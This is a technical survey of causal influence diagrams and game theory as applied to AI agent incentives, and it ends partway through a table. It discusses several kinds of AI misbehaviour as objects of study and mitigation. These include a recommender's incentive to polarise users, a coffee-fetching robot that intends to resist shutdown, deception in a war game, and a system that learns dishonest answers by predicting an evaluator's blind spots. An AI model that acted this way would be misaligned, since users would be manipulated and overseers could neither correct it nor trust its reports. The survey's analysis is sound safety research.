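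A MAID can have more subgames than the corresponding game tree, and so rule out more empty threats. Hammond and colleagues consider a version of the job market in which the firm cares about education rather than temperament. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else, and gets nothing if it rejects an applicant. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everyone and nobody goes to university. The firm would forgo 3 by rejecting a graduate, so its threat to do so is empty. But the tree has no smaller subgame that would rule the threat out, because the firm can't tell hard-working graduates from lazy ones, and a subgame can't include one of those branches without the other. In the MAID, temperament no longer has an arc to the firm's utility, so the hiring decision doesn't rely on the worker's decision rule and forms its own subgame. The firm must then hire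 graduates, and both types of worker go to university.

Subgame perfection rules out none of the three kinds of equilibrium in the original job market, because the two decisions rely on each other and so neither forms a subgame by itself.

A further refinement, *trembling-hand perfection*, requires policies to remain sensible if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. In an example with two warehouse robots, the first moves quickly or slowly, and the second sees its speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages. The second robot does best to patrol only if the first moves quickly. The first then gets an average payoff of 2 at either speed, so both speeds are subgame perfect. But the first gets 4 if the second mistakenly fails to patrol after a quick move, and only 1 if the second mistakenly patrols after a slow one. Moving quickly is therefore the better choice if there is even a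 tiny chance of these mistakes.

### When there is no equilibrium

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can use *mixed policies*. A player with a mixed policy chooses a complete deterministic plan at random before the game starts, then follows it. Policies in a MAID are usually *behavioural*, meaning the agent randomises separately at each decision. The difference can matter a great deal for a forgetful agent, but it doesn't matter for an agent with perfect recall, which can get the same results as any mixed policy by using a behavioural one.

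A simple version of an example from Hammond and colleagues shows why. A player chooses left or right twice, but forgets his first choice before making the second. His opponent sees neither choice and guesses "left" or "right". If his two choices differ, he loses 2 whatever the guess. If they match, he loses 1 if she guesses correctly and gains 1 if she doesn't. She gains whatever he loses.

If her guess were predictable, he would always choose the other side both times, and she would then change her guess. So in any equilibrium she has to randomise, which she will do only if left-left and right-right are equally likely. Let p be the probability that his first choice is left and r the probability that his second is. Since he randomises separately each time, this requires

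p × r = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

and therefore p + r = 1. The probability that his choices differ is then p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2, so he loses at least 1 on average. But he could average zero or better by choosing the side she guesses less often and sticking to it. So no pair of behavioural policies is an equilibrium.

Mixed policies remove the problem. He tosses a coin once, then chooses left both times if it lands heads and right both times if it lands tails, while she guesses at random. Both average zero, and neither can do better by changing only their own policy. But he has to remember how the coin landed, even though he can't remember what he chose.

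An equilibrium doesn't require perfect recall. A MAID has *sufficient recall* if, for each agent, the relevance graph of that agent's own decisions contains no cycles. Hammond and colleagues point out that Koller and Milch's argument shows that every such diagram has an equilibrium in behavioural policies, and they prove that at least one is subgame perfect. For a single agent, sufficient recall amounts to solubility as Lauritzen and Nilsson defined it. An agent in a Markov decision process satisfies this condition even if it doesn't remember the past. The forgetful player doesn't satisfy it, because his best rule for each choice depends on his rule for the other.

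Imperfect recall also makes equilibria harder to check. With perfect recall, an agent that can't gain by changing its rule at any one decision can't gain by changing several at once. Without perfect recall, this can fail, as it does for the firm with two drilling crews and no radio. When both crews go south, redirecting either one loses money, but redirecting both raises the firm's earnings from 40 to 100, so the plan is not an equilibrium for a firm that controls both crews. If each crew were a separate agent with the firm's earnings as its utility, the same plan would be a Nash equilibrium, because neither crew could raise those earnings alone.

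## How do other agents react when one agent's behaviour changes?

In an equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies. If someone outside the game changes one of those policies, the other policies may no longer be best responses. How the other agents react depends on whether they know about the change.

In the example of the two competing firms, suppose a regulator orders firm 1 to raise its output from 1/3 to 1/2. If firm 2 doesn't hear about the order, it keeps its output the same, and firm 1's profit falls. If the regulator announces the order, firm 2 cuts its output, and firm 1's profit rises. An ordinary intervention covers only the first case, because it sets one variable and leaves every other table and rule unchanged.

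Hammond and colleagues introduced *causal games* in 2023 to handle both cases. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arcs represent causal relationships. Once the agents have adopted policies, the analyst can find the effect of an intervention by deleting arcs in the usual way. Working out how the agents would change their policies requires a larger graph.

### Rules as nodes

In the larger graph, called a *mechanised* graph, every variable has an extra parent. For a decision, this parent is a decision-rule node, as in the graph of Newcomb's problem. For any other variable, it is a parameter node, whose value is the variable's probability table or payoff function. The job market's mechanised graph has two decision-rule nodes, one for the worker and one for the firm's hiring system, and three parameter nodes, one for temperament and one for each of the two utilities.

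Arcs into a decision-rule node show what an agent must consider when it chooses its rule. The worker's rule depends on the worker's payoffs and the firm's hiring rule. It doesn't depend on the firm's payoffs, because these affect the worker only through the hiring rule. The firm's rule depends on its own payoffs, the share of workers who are hard-working and the worker's rule.

Whether that share also has an arc to the worker's rule depends on what counts as a best rule. If a rule only has to give the highest average payoff, the share matters, because a rule for a population with no lazy workers can prescribe anything for them. If the rule has to be best for each temperament separately, there is no arc, because workers know their own temperament.

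The worker's rule and the firm's rule have arcs to each other, forming a cycle in the graph. In Pearl's causal models, an analyst can replace one variable's table and leave the others unchanged. Hammond and colleagues drop this assumption for decisions, because agents choose their rules in response to one another.

The analyst also has to specify how the agents choose, using a *rationality relation* for each decision. This is the set of decision rules that an agent might adopt, given the values of the nodes with arcs into its decision-rule node. The set can contain several rules, because an agent may be indifferent between them. If every agent chooses a best response and has only one decision, the combinations of decision rules that satisfy all the relations are the Nash equilibria.

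### Sending workers to university

When half of all workers are hard-working, the job market has three kinds of equilibrium: nobody goes to university, half of the hard workers go, or everybody goes. Workers' average payoffs are 5, 4 and 7/2 respectively.

If we observe that a worker has a degree, we can rule out the first equilibrium. In the second, every graduate is hard-working and gets a utility of 4, while in the third, graduates get 7/2 on average. So the worker's expected utility is either 4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium.

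Now suppose the government sends every worker to university without the firm finding out. In this *post-policy* intervention, the analyst solves the original game, then changes the workers' actions and leaves the firm's rule as it was. University lowers workers' payoffs by 3/2 on average. In the second and third equilibria the firm hires every graduate, so workers average 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the first, the firm expected no graduates, so its rule could hire them with any probability q. Workers then average 5q − 3/2, which ranges from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range.

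In a *pre-policy* intervention, the agents know about the change when they choose their rules, so the analyst changes the game first and then solves it. Hammond and colleagues' example is a lottery that gives half of all workers a university place, whatever their temperament. The firm knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament. Each applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires everyone, and workers' average payoff is 5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4.

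These two examples differ in the change itself as well as in what the firm knows. The same calculations for the two missing combinations separate the effects:

| Change | Workers' average if the firm doesn't know | Workers' average if the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half of them | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

Telling the firm can only help the workers here, because an informed firm hires all of them. The columns differ in what the firm knows, not in when it decides. A firm that foresaw the lottery belongs in the right-hand column even if it wrote its hiring rule years earlier.

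### Why the answer can be a set

When a game has several equilibria, a question about it has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. The announced lottery gives a single value, 17/4, because the firm has only one best response to it. But whether the lottery makes workers better off still depends on what they would have averaged without it. They gain if that average is 4 or 7/2, and lose if it is 5.

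An analyst can report the whole set, give its highest and lowest values, or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. She can also assign probabilities to the equilibria. If she considers all three equally likely, workers average 25/6 without the lottery, and the lottery gains them 1/12. But nothing in the game supports those probabilities.

The set can also be empty. No equilibrium of the original game contains the lottery rule, so an analyst who treated the lottery as an observation instead of an intervention would get no answer.

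### A ban on price discrimination

Hammond and colleagues apply the method to a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The insurers have to know about the ban to obey it, so it is a pre-policy intervention.

Hammond and colleagues model two home insurers. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching insurer costs 72% of customers £38 in time and trouble, and the rest never switch. The first insurer starts with 60% of the customers. Without a ban on charging renewing customers more than new ones, new customers pay £206, renewing customers pay £244, and customers gain £52 on average. The regulator expected customers to benefit from the ban, but the model predicts that the first insurer would charge £288 and the second £250, reducing the average gain to about £23.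 The researchers explain that, under the ban, the insurers earn more by keeping prices high for loyal customers than by cutting them to compete for the others.

These figures are doubtful because the predicted prices are not an equilibrium. At £288 and £250, the first insurer's mobile customers are indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the second insurer can attract them by charging £249, which would roughly double its profit. If they switch, the first insurer can keep them by charging £287.

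### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a worker has no degree, and we ask how well off they would have been with one if the firm had kept its hiring rule. Because the worker has no degree, we can rule out the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university. If half of the hard workers go, a worker without a degree has a 1/3 chance of being hard-working, and would have averaged 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3 with one. If nobody goes, the answer is again 5q − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues give only 7/2, which is correct if nobody goes and the firm would have hired any graduate.

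Answering counterfactual questions like this requires a *structural* causal game, which keeps all the randomness in background variables, like the single-agent models in *Agent Incentives*. The analyst also has to decide how an agent randomises. For example, suppose a firm hires 80% of graduates and 50% of other applicants, and has just rejected someone without a degree. The probability that it would have hired the same person with a degree depends on how the analyst models the firm's randomisation.

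- If the firm draws one number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and hires graduates below 0.8 and others below 0.5, the number must have been above 0.5. The chance of being hired with a degree is then 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.
- If it makes a separate draw for each kind of applicant, the rejection says nothing about the other draw, and the chance is 0.8.

The hiring rule is the same in both cases, so no record of the firm's decisions could show which is right. Hammond and colleagues assume separate draws unless the analyst knows otherwise.

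If the change in a pre-policy counterfactual would have led agents to choose new rules, the analyst has to decide how much of what she has learned about their actual rules still applies. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute every rule, because this is simpler. The alternative is to keep any rule that the change could not have affected. For example, Bob's rule for calling a tree doctor doesn't depend on when Alice would build a patio, so evidence about his rule would still apply if she had adopted a different patio rule.

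### Changes that only some agents see

Suppose the firm stops asking applicants whether they have a degree. It then hires everyone, because half of them are hard-working. If workers hear about this, none of them goes to university, and their average payoff is 5. If they don't hear about it, they keep their old rules, and their average payoff is 5, 19/4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium. In this second case only the firm knows about the change, so the change is neither fully pre-policy nor fully post-policy.

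Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extended the theory to cover such cases. They arrange the changes in a sequence. At each stage, the analyst solves the current game, fixes the rules of the agents who will not hear of any later change, and makes the next change. They prove that four operations are enough to represent any combination of changes and of agents who see them: replacing a variable's table, replacing a decision rule or parameter, adding a variable, and removing one. The analyst can also represent lying to one agent by undoing a change before the next agent chooses. The calculation is intractable in general, and all their examples are small.

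In one example based on the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each serve one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. The rules then change so that both go free if both cooperate, but only Alice is told. Bob still defects. Alice believes that mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. If she therefore chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, the hidden reward for cooperation raises their expected combined sentence from 4 years to 4.5.

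This result depends on Alice reasoning rather badly. She has to assume that Bob also knows about the reward, since otherwise she would expect him to defect and would defect too. Even if he knew, cooperating would never leave her better off than defecting.

Commitment gives a clearer case of the value of being seen. In another of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

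| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without a commitment the follower expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the commitment to bottom is secret, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets 1, not the 2 stated in the paper's text. If the leader publicly commits to tossing a coin between top and bottom, the follower still prefers right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to choose top with probability 2/3. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and the leader averages 3.67 if the follower chooses right.

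### Steering a team through one member

Agents trained by reinforcement learning find their policies by trial and error, using a numerical reward. They can adapt to a teammate's new behaviour as they train, without being told that it has changed. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a designer can use this adaptation to steer a whole team by guiding one member.

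The team shares a reward for its main task, and the chosen agent gets an extra reward for a second goal that does not conflict with that task. In the influence diagram, this agent's decision gains a new parent, called a pre-decision. In the program, the pre-decision is a small neural network that receives the agent's observations and a measure of progress towards the second goal. The network's output feeds into the part of the agent that estimates how good the agent's actions are. The designer trains this network along with the agents.

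Liu and colleagues used relevance graphs to predict the effect of guiding one agent. Without guidance, each agent's best rule depends on the others' rules, so the graph has a cycle. This makes independent learning difficult, because each agent is adapting to others that keep changing. With one guided agent, their graph has no cycle, so they expected independent learning to work better.

The experiments used a navigation game with simultaneous moves and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players take turns with incomplete information. In Hanabi, the second goal was to follow a convention that human players use. Each result is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

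| Compared with | Main task | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners without guidance | Guiding one agent did better, and matched methods that train the team centrally | Guiding one agent did better |
| The extra reward without the new network | Guiding one agent did better | Both reached it |
| Guiding every agent | About equal | Guiding one agent did better |
| LIIR and LAIES, two existing ways to coordinate a team | Guiding one agent did better | They do not pursue it |

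The unguided algorithms were IQL, VDN and QMIX in the navigation game, and IPPO, MAPPO and PQN in Hanabi. The second row of the table shows that the benefit does not come from the extra reward alone.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the Hanabi team reached the desired equilibrium because it scored highly on the second goal, but that score measures how well the agents follow the convention, not whether their policies are an equilibrium. They prove that some intervention on one agent does not reduce the chance of the desired outcome, but they do not establish how much any intervention would help. The designer must also know the structure of the game in advance. The experiments used a fixed choice of agent, so they do not show how to pick the right one.

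### Do the players gain from causal reasoning?

In this work, an outside analyst or designer does the causal reasoning. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim developed a different formalism, causal normal form games, in which the players do it themselves. A player can follow its instinct, ignore it and choose deliberately, or use it as a clue to hidden circumstances when choosing.

Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, extended this formalism to games in which a leader acts before a follower, and compared the results with the standard Stackelberg solution. The causal method did not increase total payoff in any of 100 test games. Half were random, and half came from five types Thumm designed to favour causal reasoning. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but their instincts led to the same actions as deliberate choice. In 240 simulated government contracts, the causal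 method saved no money.

Thumm argues that a rational follower responds to what the leader did, not to the reasoning behind it. A leader ignores its instincts when they are bad, and following good ones leads to the same action that deliberation would recommend. Thumm concludes that causal reasoning can offer no advantage under any solution concept based on best responses.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the job market, the firm's best response to a degree depends on why the worker got it. Similarly, a follower's best response would depend on why the leader acted if the leader's instincts responded to something hidden that affects the follower's payoff. The experiments therefore show that such cases did not arise in the games tested. They also don't test Hammond and colleagues' causal games, which are meant to predict the effects of changes, not to raise the players' payoffs.

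### Known payoffs and rational agents

A more general objection to causal games is that the analyst must know the payoffs, the probabilities and how the agents choose. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all the agents know the payoffs and probabilities. They say this assumption can be relaxed, but leave the complications to others.

Small errors in these numbers can change the answer completely. Under the announced lottery, the firm hires everyone if more than a third of workers are hard-working and nobody if fewer are. Workers average 4.17 if the share is 34% but −0.84 if it is 32%, because at 32% half of them pay for a degree and none gets a job.

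Hammond and colleagues reply that best response is only one of the rationality relations an analyst can use. Another lets an agent adopt any rule whose expected utility is within some margin of the best, and an agent could even act at random. With a margin of 0.1, a firm that knows about the lottery might turn away up to 10% of applicants, and workers would average between 15/4 and 17/4 instead of exactly 17/4. A firm that kept hiring only graduates would reject half of all applicants, and workers would average 7/4. The method can handle any of these firms, but the analyst needs evidence from outside the game to know which one applies.

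## When does an agent have reason to influence another agent?

Firm 1 gains from a publicly announced increase in its output only because firm 2 responds by cutting its own. An agent can have the same kind of reason to influence a person's opinions, a rival's beliefs or anything else through which its decision affects its payoff. Everitt and colleagues call such a reason an *instrumental control incentive* and define it for diagrams with one decision.

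Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to match the user's interests, but not to polarise the user to get more clicks. In the diagram, arcs run from the choice of posts to the user's later opinions and to clicks, and from the later opinions to clicks.

Some illustrative numbers show how the incentive arises. Suppose the user starts as a moderate, and the system fills the feed with either neutral or political posts. Users click on a neutral post with probability 0.4, whatever their opinions. A polarised user clicks on a political post with probability 0.9 and a moderate one with probability 0.3. A political feed polarises a moderate user half the time. The expected click rates are then

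neutral: 0.4

political: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

so the system chooses political posts. To find out how much of this depends on changing the user's opinions, we can combine two scenarios. The user sees political posts, but has the opinions that a neutral feed would have left. The click rate is then only 0.3.

This is a *nested counterfactual*, because it puts the answer to one what-if question (the user's opinions under a neutral feed) inside another (clicks on political posts given those opinions). In general, let X_d be the value that X would have taken under decision d, and let U_{X_d} be the agent's utility if it follows its policy but X takes that value instead. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some d gives

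E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

In the example, X is the user's later opinions, d is the neutral feed, and the two sides are 0.3 and 0.6.

A graph allows an incentive to influence X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path does not guarantee the incentive. For example, if a political feed polarised only one moderate user in ten, its click rate would be 0.36. The system would then choose neutral posts, whose click rate doesn't depend on users' opinions, so it would have no incentive to influence those opinions.

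A side effect has no path to the agent's utility. If political posts also made users quarrel with their relatives, but the quarrels didn't affect clicks, the system would have no incentive to cause them, even if every optimal policy led to them. A variable can have value of control even if the agent's decision can't affect it. If the user had been polarised from the start, political posts would get a click rate of 0.9. Control over the user's initial opinions is therefore worth 0.3, but the system has no instrumental control incentive on them because its posts come later.

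The definition requires only that the two sides differ. Suppose moderates click on political posts with probability 0.9 and polarised users with probability 0.7. Political posts are still the best choice, with a click probability of 0.8, but that probability would be 0.9 if the posts didn't change users' opinions. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions even though changing them reduces clicks.

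### Taking the incentive away

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's later opinions then have no path to the reward. If the model predicts 0.3 clicks for political posts and 0.4 for neutral ones, the system chooses neutral posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like.

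This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. If its training data came from people who had spent months reading political feeds, it might predict 0.6 for political posts, and the system would choose them again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Even a good model goes out of date if the user's interests change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

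Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method. They call part of an environment *delicate* if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it deliberately. A user's political opinions are an example, since designers may have no ethical way to rank them. A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part:

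score of action a = expected utility if the agent takes a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

If the neutral feed is the default, political posts score 0.3 and neutral posts score 0.4. Designers can estimate how opinions would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how opinions usually change, or holding opinions at their current value. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen model of the user's preferences as an example of the last approach.

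An agent trained this way can still respond to changes in the delicate part. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 and a short path earns it 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

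Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the articles were chosen at random.

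Removing the incentive therefore makes the system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Suppose moderates clicked on political posts with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. With opinions held fixed, political posts would have a higher click probability than the alternative (0.5 against 0.4), so the system would choose them and polarise half its users as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

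The method is also hard to apply. Nobody can show a user a political feed while giving them the opinions that a neutral feed would have produced. For effects that span more than one time step, experiments generally cannot determine the score, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need the right causal graph, a way to observe opinions, and an ethical judgement about what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but considered it acceptable to build users' loyalty through good recommendations.

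### Four reasons to care about a decision

The user's opinions are a chance node in these diagrams. If the user also makes decisions, we need a multi-agent influence diagram. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four patterns of paths that can give an agent a reason to care about what it chooses.

The simplest case is a *direct effect*, in which a directed path runs from the agent's decision to its own utility without passing through another decision. For example, a landowner who rents out a field for grazing earns money whatever anyone else does.

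The other three patterns work through someone else's decision. Suppose the landowner also earns a fee of 10 if the wildcatter drills, which his drilling costs already include. A directed path must run from her decision to his, and from his decision to her utility. The patterns differ in how her decision bears on *his* utility:

| Pattern | Path from the agent's decision to the other agent's utility | Example |
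|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A directed path that avoids the other agent's decision | The landowner builds a road that makes drilling cheaper |
| Signalling | A path that runs backwards from the decision to something that influenced it, then on to the other's utility | A hard-working applicant gets a degree, and the firm cares about temperament |
| Revealing or denying | A path that starts forwards from the decision and passes through a collider | The landowner decides whether to allow a seismic test |

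In the last two patterns, the other agent's observations must leave the path open. Signalling also requires the hidden information to affect the signaller's own utility. The worker's temperament does this because going to university reduces a lazy worker's utility more.

In the landowner's case, the path is *permission* → *seismic result* ← *oil* → *drilling payoff*, and the wildcatter sees the result. If she forbids the test, he drills and she earns 10. If she allows a free test, he drills only when it shows an open or closed structure, which has probability 0.59, so she earns 5.9 on average and should forbid the test. But if drilling cost 30 more, he would lose 10 on average by drilling without a test, so he wouldn't drill. He would still drill if a test showed an open or closed structure, so she should allow it.

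Revealing information can also influence an agent that doesn't use probabilities. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), one player compares only the worst outcomes of its actions. A second player reveals information that rules out a bad outcome, which changes the first player's choice and raises the second player's payoff from 2 to 3.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that if none of the four patterns holds for a decision, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. If one of them holds, the agent does have a reason under some choice of probabilities and payoffs. The proof assumes that the agents use *well-distinguishing* strategies, meaning that they respond differently to two pieces of information only if the difference matters to them. Without this assumption, a firm that was indifferent between hiring and rejecting could hire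 only applicants in blue ties. Applicants would then have a reason to wear blue ties, even though none of the patterns held.

*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) uses the result to simplify games. Its algorithm replaces each decision that has none of the patterns with a random choice and deletes the information arcs into it. It also deletes other information arcs that the agents can ignore, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. An equilibrium of the smaller game, with random choices at the removed decisions, is also an equilibrium of the original. In some games this saves an exponential amount of computing time.

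An analyst can find the patterns without knowing the exact payoffs. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends them to games whose players may disagree about the game itself. Antos and Pfeffer describe an intelligence agency that may contain two infiltrators. Agents who can manipulate, signal, or reveal and deny information deserve more suspicion, and the paths show which reports they would have reason to falsify. The paper also reports that people made better decisions in a complex game when given advice based on the patterns.

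"Manipulation" is a technical term here and does not imply harm or deception. The landowner's road can benefit both her and the wildcatter, and the wildcatter knows what she has done.

### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

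For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If her car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows he will. Ward and colleagues say their definition covers *direct* intent, and that *indirect* intent is a separate legal notion that includes nearly certain side effects. A lawyer might still hold Bob responsible for the car on the basis of indirect intent.

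Two refinements to the definition deal with harder cases. The first covers actions with several goals. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore looks for a smallest *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good, and counts everything in that set as intended. That set leaves out the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. The second refinement concerns chance. A spy sends signals to lead submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to enter a minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

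The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off, because it would skip either step if its result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that a graph allows an agent to intend an outcome when a directed path runs from the decision through the outcome's variable to a utility. The same condition applies to an instrumental control incentive.

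However, intent and an instrumental control incentive can differ once we add numbers. In the recommendation example, suppose the neutral feed were also guaranteed to polarise half of its users. Its click rate would be 0.4, still below the political feed's 0.6. So the system does not intend to polarise anyone, although it has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. Now suppose the system can also show mild political posts, which polarise nobody but otherwise get the same clicks as the political feed from each type of user. Their click rate is 0.3, but it would be 0.6 if they were guaranteed to polarise half of the users, which matches the political feed. The system now intends to polarise users, even though it chooses the same feed with the same results. Whether an outcome counts as intended can therefore depend on which alternatives the analyst includes.

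Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allowed agents to intend outcomes they didn't believe they could influence. Ward and colleagues' definition rules this out.

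Some researchers, such as Murray Shanahan, warn against saying that AI systems believe or intend things. Ward and colleagues respond with a behavioural version of their definition, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. In 2024 they used this test to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and of language models of the time. It agrees with the belief-based version of the definition if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and adapts only to gain utility. The test could miss the intention of an agent that carried on out of habit.

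### Deception

Ward and three co-authors defined deception in 2023, also using the idea of intention. In the version given by *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the claim, and
3. S does not believe the claim.

In the paper's example, a war game, agent S is either strong or weak and chooses to defend or retreat. Agent T sees this choice but not S's strength, then decides whether to attack. In equilibrium, S defends even when it is weak, and T attacks only if S retreats. When a weak S defends, T wrongly believes that S is strong. S also intends T not to attack, because if T were guaranteed not to attack, S would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak.

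The third condition excludes honest mistakes. It doesn't require S to believe the claim is false, so an agent that makes a confident claim without any idea whether it is true can also be deceptive.

As stated, the conditions seem to count too many cases as deception. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts her prices to attract a customer, who buys partly because he wrongly thinks that the shop is family-owned. She knows it isn't, but has done nothing to give him that impression. She intentionally causes his purchase, and he has a false belief that she doesn't share, but most people would not say that she has deceived him. This could be solved by also requiring that T would not have the false belief if S had followed the alternative policy. The customer would have believed the shop was family-owned whatever her prices were. The conditions would still cover a shopkeeper who hid a notice that would have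 corrected him.

### When the truth is hidden from the evaluator

An AI system can learn to give dishonest answers even if it has no incentive to influence the person who checks them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers could train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021.

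In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reads pieces of code and labels them correct or incorrect. The true answer, Y, and the evaluator's judgement of it, E, are chance nodes, and the system's answer, D, is a decision node. The utility is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. No arc runs from Y to the utility, because the evaluator can reward the system only according to her own judgement.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's call is honest but not truthful when the linesman makes a rare mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. If the evaluator could always see the truth, rewarding correct answers would therefore also reward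 honesty.

A system can have reason to be dishonest when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose she judges 1,000 pieces of code and always misses one type of bug, which appears in 50 of them. An honest system that spots the bug agrees with her 950 times. A system that predicts her judgement agrees every time, so it gets more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be dishonest. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because the system cannot predict them and may still do best by being honest.

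The main theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. An honest system and one that simulates her judgement then give the same 1,000 answers and earn the same reward. They differ only on later code with a bug too subtle for her to notice, which the honest system calls "incorrect" and the simulator calls "correct". If the training method doesn't favour any system over others that do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

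In the formal model, the system's answer does not affect the evaluator's judgement. No directed path runs from D through E to the utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on her judgement and only has to forecast it.

The theorem assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers to one of those variables. It also assumes that the system perceives its observations correctly and chooses the best policy for every version of the environment used in training. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system's concepts might be quite different from its developers', which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

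Indifference is the most important assumption, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from it. Real training methods may not be indifferent and may favour some solutions over others, and the theorem gives no probability that a system will be dishonest. It also does not cover methods that look inside the system and reward it for reporting what it represents as true. The paper's title is therefore broader than its result, which is that feedback on behaviour alone cannot *guarantee* honesty when the evaluator could make mistakes outside training.

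Economists and statisticians already have payment rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. These rules take the forecaster's goals as given and base payment on what actually happens. They don't solve the problem for developers, who want a system that remains honest after training, when nobody may be able to check its answers and no reward depends on them.

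## How can one tell which variables are decisions, and whose?

The analyst usually decides by hand which nodes are decisions, and the incentives she infers from the diagram depend on that choice. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying the decisions by experiment. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse sets off left or right across an icy floor. It reaches the square it was heading for with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

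Setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off to the left with probability 0.3. Suppose we watch many trials and the mouse always sets off to the right. We could draw its move as a decision node, or as a chance node whose table gives "right" a probability of 1. Both drawings fit every trial. They give different forecasts if something changes and the mouse has time to learn about it:

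| Change | Forecast with a chance node | Forecast with a decision node |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right, gets the cheese 70% of the time | Right, 70% |
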